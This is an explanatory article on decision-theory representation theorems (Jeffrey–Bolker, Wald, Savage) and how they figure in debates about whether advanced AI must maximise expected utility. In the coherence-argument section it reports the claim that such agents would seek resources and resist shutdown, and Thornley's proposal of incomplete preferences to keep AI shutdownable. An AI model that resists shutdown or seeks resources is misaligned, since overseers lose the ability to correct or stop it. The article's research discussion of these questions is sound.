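Averaging takes the place of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition but is much weaker. Independence covers mixtures of two options with any probabilities, whereas in "A or B" each proposition keeps the probability it already has. Allais's choices, which violate Savage's sure-thing principle, do not directly conflict with averaging. Averaging also requires every possible proposition to have a probability above 0, which avoids the zeros that complicate Wald's theorem. If B had probability 0, "A or B" would be exactly as good as A even when B was worse, which averaging rules out.

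Impartiality is harder to justify. It requires a test for whether two equally desirable propositions are equally probable to give the same result whatever third proposition is used. Suppose A and B have desirability 0, C has desirability 10, and A and C each have probability 0.1. Then "A or C" has desirability 5. If B has probability 0.3, "B or C" has desirability 2.5, because B is more probable than A and so dilutes C more. The two combinations are equally desirable only if A and B are equally probable. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it". Broome finds it unsatisfactory that this explanation relies on the formula the axiom is meant to help derive, but he thinks Savage's P4 has the same defect.

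Bolker proved the mathematical result in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and interpreted it for decision theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). If preferences on a complete atomless algebra meet the four conditions, there are two measures, P and V, such that proposition A is at least as good as proposition B exactly when V(A)/P(A) is at least V(B)/P(B). A measure here is a quantity that adds up over incompatible propositions. P is a probability, and V can be negative. Desirability is the ratio V/P, so V is probability times desirability. Jeffrey's formula follows because both measures add up.

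Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, a talk at a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, showed what each axiom contributes. Each desirability level x has a quantity J(x, A) = x × P(A) − V(A), which is zero if A has desirability x, positive if A's desirability is lower and negative if it is higher. For a fixed x, this quantity adds up over incompatible propositions, and for a fixed A, it rises with x. Any family of quantities with these properties gives a ranking that satisfies averaging, and every numerical scale that averages comes from such a family. Impartiality adds only that the family can be built from two measures, P and V.

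Without impartiality, an agent could give a proposition one weight when it is combined with good propositions and another when it is combined with bad ones. Suppose A and B have desirability 0, C has 1 and D has −1. Each has weight 1, except that B has weight 1.5 in any combination whose desirability is below 0. Then "A or C" and "B or C" both have desirability 0.5, but "A or D" has −0.5 and "B or D" has −0.4. The desirability of every combination still lies between those of its parts, yet A and B pass the test for equal probability when the third proposition is C and fail it when the third is D.

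Bolker called impartiality a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". The remark weakens Jeffrey's claim that the theory's main virtue was to do without gambles. The agent no longer has to imagine a coin toss controlling the weather, but its preferences must be as uniform as if it had compared such gambles. Bolker also compared impartiality to Euclid's parallel postulate, and asked how much decision theory would survive under weaker assumptions, as geometry had survived without the postulate.

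### Why the probabilities are not unique

Suppose exactly one of A and B is true, and nothing matters to the agent except which. Each has probability 1/2. A has desirability 1, B has −1, and these values are the same throughout each proposition, however finely one divides it. A different pair of probabilities and desirabilities gives exactly the same preferences:

| Proposition | Probability | Desirability | Alternative probability | Alternative desirability |
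|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| B | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |

Any proposition made up of a part of A with original probability a and a part of B with original probability b has desirability (a − b)/(a + b) on the first assignment and (a − b)/(1.5a + 0.5b) on the second. Both values rise as a grows relative to b, so the two assignments rank all such propositions in the same order. Which of two propositions is more probable can still differ between the assignments. For example, half of A is less probable than three quarters of B on the first (1/4 against 3/8) but more probable on the second (3/8 against 3/16).

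We can draw each proposition as an arrow from the origin, with its probability as the horizontal coordinate and its probability times its desirability as the vertical one. The slope of an arrow is then the proposition's desirability, and the arrow for "A or B" is the sum of the arrows for A and B. Changing to the alternative assignment moves the tip of every arrow sideways in proportion to its height. A moves from (1/2, 1/2) to (3/4, 1/2) and B from (1/2, −1/2) to (1/4, −1/2). The slopes change but stay in the same order.

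In general, with the desirability of a certain truth kept at 0, one can multiply the probability of each proposition by 1 + c × des and replace its desirability by des/(1 + c × des) without changing the preferences, as long as c keeps all the probabilities positive. Bolker's uniqueness theorem implies that the only other change possible is a change of unit. In the table c is 1/2, but any value between −1 and 1 would do, so the preferences are compatible with every probability for A strictly between 0 and 1. They do fix the relative probabilities of equally desirable propositions, such as two parts of A, and the probability of anything exactly as good as a certain truth, such as the result of a coin toss the agent doesn't care about.

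The ambiguity extends to whether the agent sees its own choice as evidence about the world. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/4 to each combination of rain or dry weather with taking or leaving an umbrella, so that rain has probability 1/2 whether or not the agent takes it. Leaving the umbrella has desirability 1 if the weather is dry and −1 if it rains, and taking it has desirability 0 either way. With c = 1/2, the same preferences also fit an agent that gives rain probability 1/2 if it takes the umbrella but only 1/4 if it leaves it.

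Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, describe the trade-off as one between optimism and contentment. Raising the probability of A from 1/2 to 3/4 makes the agent more optimistic about A but less content, since A is now only 2/3 above neutral and B is 2 below.

Savage avoids this trade-off, apart from the problem of utilities that vary with the state, because his agent also ranks bets that attach the same prize to A or to B. In Jeffrey's theory, uniqueness returns if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, since any c other than 0 would then make some probability negative. The wider the range of desirabilities, the less the probability of a proposition with a given desirability can change. If desirabilities run from −100 to 100, the probability of a proposition with desirability 1 can change by at most 1%. Savage's postulates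 exclude unlimited utilities, but the proof of this relies on gambles that Jeffrey's agent can't construct. Broome notes, however, that nobody has given an intuitive account of which preferences make desirability unlimited in both directions.

Another remedy is to add information. The philosopher James Joyce proposed a separate ranking of propositions by likelihood. If an agent ranked A and B as equally likely, that would rule out the 3/4–1/4 assignment, but it makes part of the agent's beliefs an input to the theorem. Richard Bradley instead added conditionals, such as "if it rains, the match will be cancelled", to the propositions the agent ranks. Samet and Schmeidler obtain uniqueness by comparing rankings of events across many acts, which brings back some of Savage's apparatus. Joyce thinks the original theorem should leave the probabilities open, because we should not expect reasonable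 conditions on preference to determine all of a person's beliefs.

### Probabilities for one's own acts

If "I take the umbrella" is a proposition like any other, the agent must have a probability for it while still deciding. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi denied that this makes sense. *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) sets out one of their arguments, which takes probabilities to be betting rates. Someone offered a bet that pays $10 if they take the umbrella can win it by taking the umbrella. Whether they accept the bet depends on what they would gain and on how much they mind carrying an umbrella, so the odds they accept don't measure how likely they thought the act was.

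In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek defends assigning probabilities to your own choices as you deliberate. He argues that you know more about your intentions than onlookers do, so it would be odd if they could assign a probability to your choice and you could not. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) compare the deliberating agent to an airport arrivals board whose flaps are still turning. The board may hold a record of the old arrival time, but nobody should rely on it until the update is finished. They think the dispute is partly about what to call a degree of belief.

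The betting argument counts against one way of measuring the probabilities an agent assigns to its own acts, but it does not show that these probabilities don't exist. An agent doesn't need them to compare two acts, because the desirability of an act depends on the probabilities of other things given that act. They do matter when the agent ranks a combination such as "I take the umbrella or the match is cancelled", and Bolker's theorem requires a ranking of such combinations too.

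### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Using probabilities given an act causes trouble when the act is a sign of something it does not bring about. Broome discusses a case from the philosopher David Lewis in which you and your twin each choose, separately, whether to act nice or nasty. You care only about your own payoff, and you know that the two of you think very much alike. Your payoffs are:

| | Twin acts nice | Twin acts nasty |
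|---|---|---|
| You act nice | 5 | 0 |
| You act nasty | 7 | 1 |

Suppose your twin's choice matches yours with probability 0.9, whichever you make. Acting nice then has desirability 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and acting nasty has desirability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Acting nice is more desirable whenever the probability of a match is above 7/11. Yet acting nasty gives you a better outcome whatever your twin does (7 instead of 5 if your twin is nice, and 1 instead of 0 if your twin is nasty).

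Causal decision theorists conclude that the formula confuses evidence with causes. Acting nice is a sign that your twin will too, but it doesn't influence her. If q is the probability that she acts nice, and your choice does not change it, acting nice is worth 5q and acting nasty is worth 1 + 6q, which is always more. Broome agrees that acting nice is the wrong choice, and he thinks cases like this are common. For example, someone deciding whether to join a union could get its benefits without paying dues, but may expect similar people to decide the same way.

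Broome responds by treating desirability as a measure of value rather than a guide to choice. If you learned that you were going to act nice, you would have reason to be pleased, because your twin would probably do the same. In that sense it would be better for you if you acted nice, although you ought to act nasty. This reading preserves the formula but changes the evidence needed to apply the theorem. An observer who inferred from your nasty act that you ranked it higher would get your desirabilities backwards. Samet and Schmeidler accept that desirability is not choice data and suggest inferring it from people's reports about their lives or from measurements of brain activity.

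A second reply separates the framework from the decision rule. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that Jeffrey and Bolker represent beliefs and desires but leave open which of several rules an agent uses to act on them. Evidential decision theory picks the act with the highest desirability. Causal decision theory can use the same propositions, but it replaces the probability that your twin is nice given that you are nice with the probability that she would be nice if something made you act nice. The causal rule therefore needs beliefs about causes, which Bolker's axioms do not supply. An agent that follows this rule will not always choose the act with the highest desirability.

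Some researchers deliberately adopt the evidential rule. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, models agents that treat their own actions, as well as their observations, as evidence about the world. These agents choose using the resulting conditional probabilities, as the evidential reasoner does in the twin case.

### Utility without complete worlds

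An atomless algebra contains no complete description of a world, so a utility function over worlds has nothing to apply to. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, regards this as an advantage. He argues against the view that an agent's goals are a computable function from complete physical descriptions of the universe to numbers. If an agent cares about tables, chairs or people, such a function would have to identify them in a description of particles. An agent that instead assigns expected utilities to propositions can value these things directly.

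His main example is a button that gives utility 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 if the agent never does. No program can calculate this utility from the complete history of the world in every case. If the agent has not pressed the button in the first million days, the program must keep checking later days, and if the agent never presses it, the program never finishes. An agent can still estimate the utility as it goes along. Suppose it gives probability 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on day 1, 1/8 to day 2 and so on. Its expected utility is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day without a press and about −7.8 after three.

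A critical review posted with the essay shows that this does not always work. Suppose a computer program is chosen at random, and the agent presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. One can compute the probability of any finite stretch of this history, but the probability that the agent ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts. No program can compute this number, which is known as Chaitin's constant. The reviewer agrees that goals should not be tied to a particular theory of physics, but thinks Jeffrey and Bolker offer at most a hint of a solution, because they do not specify the language of the propositions or how the agent should revise the propositions' desirabilities.

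Demski later replied that he had combined three points: that beliefs can be about events without worlds, that utilities can too, and that uncomputable utilities seem less strange once one accepts this. The reviewer's example concerns the third point. It shows that taking propositions as basic does not guarantee that the agent can calculate their desirabilities, but it does not refute the first two points.

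### Agents inside the world they reason about

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* recommends Jeffrey and Bolker's theory for agents that regard themselves as part of the physical world, because it meets two requirements. The model should include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including those about itself, and it should leave out anything the agent is certain cannot happen. Savage's theory fails the first requirement because his agent has no probabilities for its own acts, and the second because his agent must rank impossible acts.

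In the discussion below the essay, one commenter replied that Savage's "states" and "acts" could be read more broadly to include facts about the agent. Another asked how the framework would describe agents whose preferences are incomplete or cyclic. The essay's defenders replied that the standard version assumes a complete and consistent ranking, as Savage's does, but that one could keep the propositions and weaken the axioms. They also conceded that some versions of causal decision theory would violate the second requirement, read strictly, because the agent must consider what would follow from acts it is certain it won't perform. The reply that resolves the twin case may therefore make the framework less austere than the essay would like.

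In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) use probabilities for acts to model an agent that is still working out what it wants. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and at first each considers only dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection, the arborist realises she mainly wants the seeds, and the baker realises he mainly wants the rind. "We divide the orange" then splits into more specific acts, and the agent needs a probability for each to relate their values to the value of the original act.

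London and Mohseni assume that the agent's present valuation of an act equals the valuation it expects to have after thinking the act through. Suppose "we divide the orange" has desirability 5 for the arborist, and there are two possible divisions: one gives her the seeds, worth 8, and the other gives her the rind, worth 2. If the two divisions are equally probable given that they divide the orange, the average is still 5. The arborist gains from reflection because she can now propose the division worth 8, and the baker, who wants the rind, has reason to agree.

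## The theorems in arguments about what agents must be like (2018–2026)

In July 2018 Demski argued in *Complete Class* that Wald's theorem gives a better reason to maximise expected utility than the two usual arguments, which rely on Dutch books and money pumps. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent with circular preferences holding what it started with, but with less money.

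Demski grants that both arguments are useful in practice. Someone who prefers strawberry ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to vanilla and vanilla to strawberry may keep changing their mind and never get any. But both arguments make the rationality of an agent's current decision depend on what would happen in a game that nobody may ever offer it. They also equate belief with willingness to bet and preference with willingness to pay, which are not quite the same. Wald's theorem needs no opponent, because in the same decision the agent could have followed the rule that dominates its own. Demski describes this as pointing out irrationality by helping the agent instead of exploiting it.

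### Removing the probabilities from Wald's theorem

Wald takes numerical losses and known probabilities as given. An argument that agents should use probability and utility can't assume either, so Demski tries to remove both assumptions.

He makes errors part of the state, so that each state determines the observation and observations no longer need their own probabilities. For example, he splits the state in which the temperature is zero and the thermometer is sometimes wrong into two states. The temperature is zero in both, but the thermometer reads zero in the first and one in the second. The theorem then applies as before.

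This weakens the conclusion. In the earlier example of the doctor, the states become "ill with a positive test", "ill with a negative test" and so on, and the theorem no longer assumes that the test is usually right. Treating only after a negative test was the one inadmissible rule. It now becomes admissible, because it is the best rule for a doctor who thinks the test is usually wrong.

Instead of numerical losses, Demski assumes only that the agent ranks the options within each state. He then applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem inside each state to get utilities. The researcher Jessica Taylor objected in the comments that the theorem is about lotteries and so already involves probabilities. Demski replied that this was an intermediate step and that he later removes those probabilities by treating the coin tosses as part of the world.

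An agent violates independence if it prefers A to B but prefers "B if heads, C if tails" to "A if heads, C if tails". If heads and tails are separate states, the option with A is better under heads and equal under tails, so it dominates the option the agent prefers. Independence then follows from admissibility, as long as the agent's preference between A and B doesn't depend on the coin.

Demski only sketches this last repair, and it leaves a gap. In the earlier example with three actions, tossing a coin between (10, 1) and (1, 10) beats (2, 2) in both states, but only if we average over heads and tails. Once heads and tails are separate states, the toss sometimes gives 1 where (2, 2) gives 2, so it no longer dominates. Demski therefore has to justify the averaging without assuming a probability for heads. He relies on a theorem by Marcus Pivato that represents certain preferences over infinitely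 many coordinates as sums of utilities. The theorem does not need the continuity condition, but without it some utilities may be infinite. Demski said a detailed version was in progress. Years later a commenter asked him to explain the step about independence and got no answer.

### States as people

Demski also reads the states as people and the actions as collective choices, much as Che and colleagues do in welfare economics. A choice is Pareto-optimal if no other is better for someone and worse for no one, and by Wald's proof any such choice maximises a weighted sum of the people's utilities. This result is close to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that is often used to defend utilitarianism. The weights need not be equal, but Taylor pointed out that utilitarians normally require equal consideration for everyone. Demski thinks further arguments could favour equal weights, just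 as they could favour a spread-out prior.

If the people also make observations and have different beliefs, the weights change over time. Andrew Critch showed that a Pareto-optimal policy updates each person's weight by Bayes' rule, according to how well that person predicted what happened. For example, if two people start with equal weights and give rain probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, their weights become 2/3 and 1/3 after it rains. Someone with badly mistaken beliefs can lose nearly all influence, which Demski concedes may be too harsh.

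The comparison with groups also led to Taylor's main objection. One can describe any Pareto-optimal outcome afterwards as the maximum of a weighted sum, even if the group did not choose it by maximizing that sum. Her example was Nash bargaining, in which the parties settle on the outcome with the highest product of their gains. She added that the same criticism applies to Bayesianism.

For example, suppose an agent treats two states like two bargainers and picks the option with the highest product of payoffs. From the mixtures of (10, 0) and (0, 4), it picks (5, 2), which fits only a prior that gives the first state probability 2/7. From the mixtures of (10, 0) and (0, 10), it picks (5, 5), which fits only a prior of 1/2. Both choices are admissible, but no single prior fits both.

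If the payoffs of the two decisions are added together, the agent gets 10 in the first state and 7 in the second. By choosing (10, 0) and then (2, 8), it could have had 12 and 8. Applying Wald's theorem to both decisions together therefore exposes the inconsistency. But an agent that avoided the inconsistency would still only have a prior that someone else worked out afterwards. Demski basically agreed with Taylor, and said he would like to know what alternative to Bayesian decision theory the comparison with bargaining would suggest.

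### The coherence argument and incomplete preferences

Others have used the theorems to predict what advanced AI will be like. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a line of thought on which such systems will tend to be goal-directed, meaning that they consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. She defends a version of it against the researcher Rohin Shah. The argument has two premises:

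1. If an agent cannot be represented as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.

It follows that sufficiently advanced agents can be represented as maximising expected utility. Those who use the argument often add that such agents would seek resources and resist being shut down.

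In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem establishes the first premise. Savage's theorem and the Jeffrey–Bolker theorem do not mention dominated strategies. Wald's theorem does, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. If the agent cannot rank the results of two actions in some state, numbers cannot represent how well each action does in that state, so the proof lacks the points it needs to separate with a surface.

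An agent with incomplete preferences might still seem open to a money pump. Let A be a job in law, A− the same job with a slightly lower salary, and B a job in music. The agent prefers A to A−, but cannot rank B against either. It starts with A and may swap it for B, since B is not worse than A. It may then swap B for A−, since A− is not worse than B, and end up with A− when it could have kept A.

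However, the agent's preferences don't force it to make both swaps. Thornley suggests a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. After swapping A for B, the agent refuses A− and keeps B, which is not worse than A.

An agent that has transitive strict preferences and plans ahead never has to act against those preferences to follow this policy. Suppose it turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. The policy conflicts with its preferences if it prefers X to Y but X is worse than A. By transitivity, Y is then worse than A too, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have kept A. The defence assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming and can predict its own later choices. Without that knowledge it may end up with A−, but Thornley would attribute this to its ignorance rather than its preferences.

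Some of Thornley's critics replied that every summary of a theorem leaves out assumptions, and that the first premise is true of agents with complete and transitive preferences. Thornley accepts that Wald's theorem shows the premise is true of such agents. But he objects that completeness is a large part of what the argument was meant to establish, so one can't assume it.

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with incomplete preferences still misses out on gains, which it could get by completing them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new topping. Three of the toppings have these utilities:

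| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni. They would do better with a contract in which each gives up a veto with some probability, with the probabilities chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before.

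Suppose that on 10% of evenings they could swap mushroom for anchovy, and on a different 20% they could swap anchovy for pepperoni. John gives up his veto over the first swap, and David gives up his veto over the second with probability 1/2. They then have mushroom on 10% fewer evenings and pepperoni on 10% more, and each gains 0.1 on average. Once both have given up their vetoes, the pair's ranking of the three toppings is complete.

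Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument that still needs a rigorous version. John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and they must agree about which offers are likely. The argument also depends on the veto. An agent that knew it could swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni could accept both swaps without a contract, because neither is a swap for something worse. It would only have to compare whole plans and reject any that is worse than another. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives theorems showing that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated strategies. This matters for Thornley's proposal to give AI systems incomplete preferences so that they will let people shut them down.

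### The integer game

Another response was to look for a theorem that would establish the first premise. *Let's look for coherence theorems* considers a player who knows the rules of a game but not a hidden state, and who may receive information and act over many turns. The player may be unable to rank some of the outcomes. The essay states the conjecture that any strategy is dominated unless it maximises expected utility for some probabilities and utilities that respect the player's preferences, then disproves it using a game as a counterexample.

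The player may pass or name a positive integer. The player loses if the integer is the hidden one and wins otherwise. Winning is better than passing, which is better than losing. No strategy of naming an integer dominates passing, because any integer might be the hidden one.

Yet passing never maximises expected utility. Suppose winning is better than passing by b and losing is worse than passing by a. If the integer n has probability p of being the hidden one, naming n is better than passing by b(1 − p) − ap, which is positive when p is below b/(a + b). The integers' probabilities add up to at most 1, so only finitely many can be as high as b/(a + b), and naming any of the others is better than passing. Even if losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, all but at most 1,000,001 integers are worth naming.

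The example works only if the player has infinitely many integers to name. Suppose the hidden integer lies between 1 and 10, and the player may name only those numbers. If each is equally likely and losing is ten times as bad as winning is good, naming any of them has expected value 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so passing is best.

It also depends on excluding the randomisation that Wald allows. Suppose losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, and the player picks at random from the first 2,000,002 integers. Whatever the hidden integer is, the chance of losing is at most 1 in 2,000,002, and the expected gain is at least half the value of winning. If the player values gambles by expected utility, this strategy dominates passing. The game is therefore not a counterexample to Wald's theorem, but it shows that the first premise doesn't follow from dominance alone in every game.

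According to the essay, the conjecture holds for games with one turn. This must mean games with finitely many options, since the player could also name an integer in a single turn. The essay leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed limit on the number of turns.

One commenter thought the definition of dominance was too strict, because a player who refuses every bet that might lose is never dominated, however good the odds are. The essay's author replied that one can't appeal to good odds, because the theorem is supposed to prove that odds exist.

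### Agents that choose their successors

A theorem from April 2026 relies on neither money pumps nor dominance. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* begins with an agent that chooses from an ordered list of lotteries, and makes two assumptions. The first is that the agent is a consequentialist, which here means that its choice depends only on the list. This allows very odd behaviour, such as always choosing the first option, or choosing the one whose expected value is closest to 12.

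The agent must also be reflectively stable. For example, a leader who is about to retire may have to choose a successor without knowing which situation the successor will face. If some candidate would get the same results as the leader in every situation, a reflectively stable leader must choose that candidate or another who would get the same results.

An agent that always chooses the first option fails this test. From the list "apple, bread" it chooses the apple, and from "bread, apple" it chooses the bread. Now consider two succession problems:

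- **Both lists are equally likely.** The first candidate would choose as the leader does, and so has an even chance of getting an apple or bread. The second would always take the apple. The leader should choose the first candidate.
- **The list is "apple, bread" half the time, and otherwise there are only apples.** The first candidate would take the bread when possible, and so again has an even chance of getting an apple or bread. The second would take the apple from the list, as the leader does, and so always gets an apple. The leader should choose the second candidate.

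In both problems, the leader's first option is an even chance of an apple or bread, and the second is an apple for certain. A consequentialist must make the same choice both times, so it can't be right in both.

The proof generalises this example. If the agent gives up a change from one lottery to another in one situation, it can't give up the opposite change in a different situation. The separating hyperplane theorem, which gives a prior in Wald's proof, then implies that the changes the agent gives up lie on one side of a flat surface. Here the slope of the surface gives the utilities of the outcomes. If two lotteries tie, a second utility function decides between them, then a third, until no ties remain. The converse also holds, so among consequentialists the reflectively stable agents are exactly those that maximise expected utility, with ties broken this way.

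The theorem doesn't assume that the agent has preferences, but it takes as given the probabilities in every lottery and the probability of each situation the successor might face. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, it derives goals but not beliefs. It also excludes Thornley's policy from the start, because an agent that refuses A− after giving up A is responding to its history as well as its current options.

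The essay's author concedes that people choose their successors no more often than they meet money pumps, but hopes that something similar applies to thinking. An agent that commits to a plan before it knows what it will observe is in effect choosing what its later self will do. But a real agent has to work out its lotteries instead of receiving them as a list, and its thinking can change how well it predicts what it will observe.

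### From "as if" to real beliefs and goals

An agent that can be represented as maximising expected utility need not have the beliefs and goals that the representation assigns to it. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, observe that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller who never tires. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but keeps his own preferences. A representation theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer match his beliefs and desires.

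Meacham and Weisberg argue that settling for the weaker conclusion that agents should act as if they had probabilities and utilities "just gives up the game". Acting this way amounts to having preferences that meet the theorem's conditions, or slightly weaker ones, and the argument already assumed that agents should meet them.

The claim that an agent's beliefs are probabilities is also open to challenge. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda replaced each probability p with 9p + 1, which runs from 1 to 10 and breaks the rules of probability. He changed the decision rule to match. For each outcome, the agent multiplies the new number by the outcome's utility and subtracts that utility, then adds up the answers. Suppose rain has probability 0.3 and a bet pays 10 units of utility if it rains and 0 if not. The bet's expected utility is 3. On Zynda's scale rain gets 3.7, so the bet is worth 3.7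 × 10 − 10 = 27. Every act is worth nine times as much as before, so the ranking stays the same and the agent's choices fit either scale.

In the conference talk *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott (2026) compares this with measuring length. When we lay two rods end to end, we add their lengths. We could instead record a length of x as 10^x and multiply. The laws of physics would look different, but they would describe the same lengths. Elliott argues that Zynda's numbers likewise describe the same beliefs in another format, because they play the same part in a theory with the same structure.

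Elliott thinks other alternatives really are different. One changes the probabilities and compensates with utilities that vary with the state, as in the earlier example of money under inflation. Another adds an attitude to risk. One agent might give rain a probability of 0.5 but decide as if it were 0.3, while another might give it 0.3 and decide accordingly. These agents can have the same preferences but different beliefs.

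This matters only if beliefs are more than a summary of preferences. On the view that they are just a summary, which Elliott calls constructivism, all these representations are equivalent. He defends a form of realism, on which beliefs are a psychological quantity that helps to cause preferences. In expected utility theory, any beliefs can be combined with any utilities, and each combination determines a preference ranking. If realism is right, an agent's goals could change while its beliefs stayed the same, and its ranking would change accordingly. Holmes with Moriarty's mind and his own old preferences does not fit this pattern. An observer could not tell this from his ranking alone, but would have to see how his choices changed when he learned something new or came to want something else.
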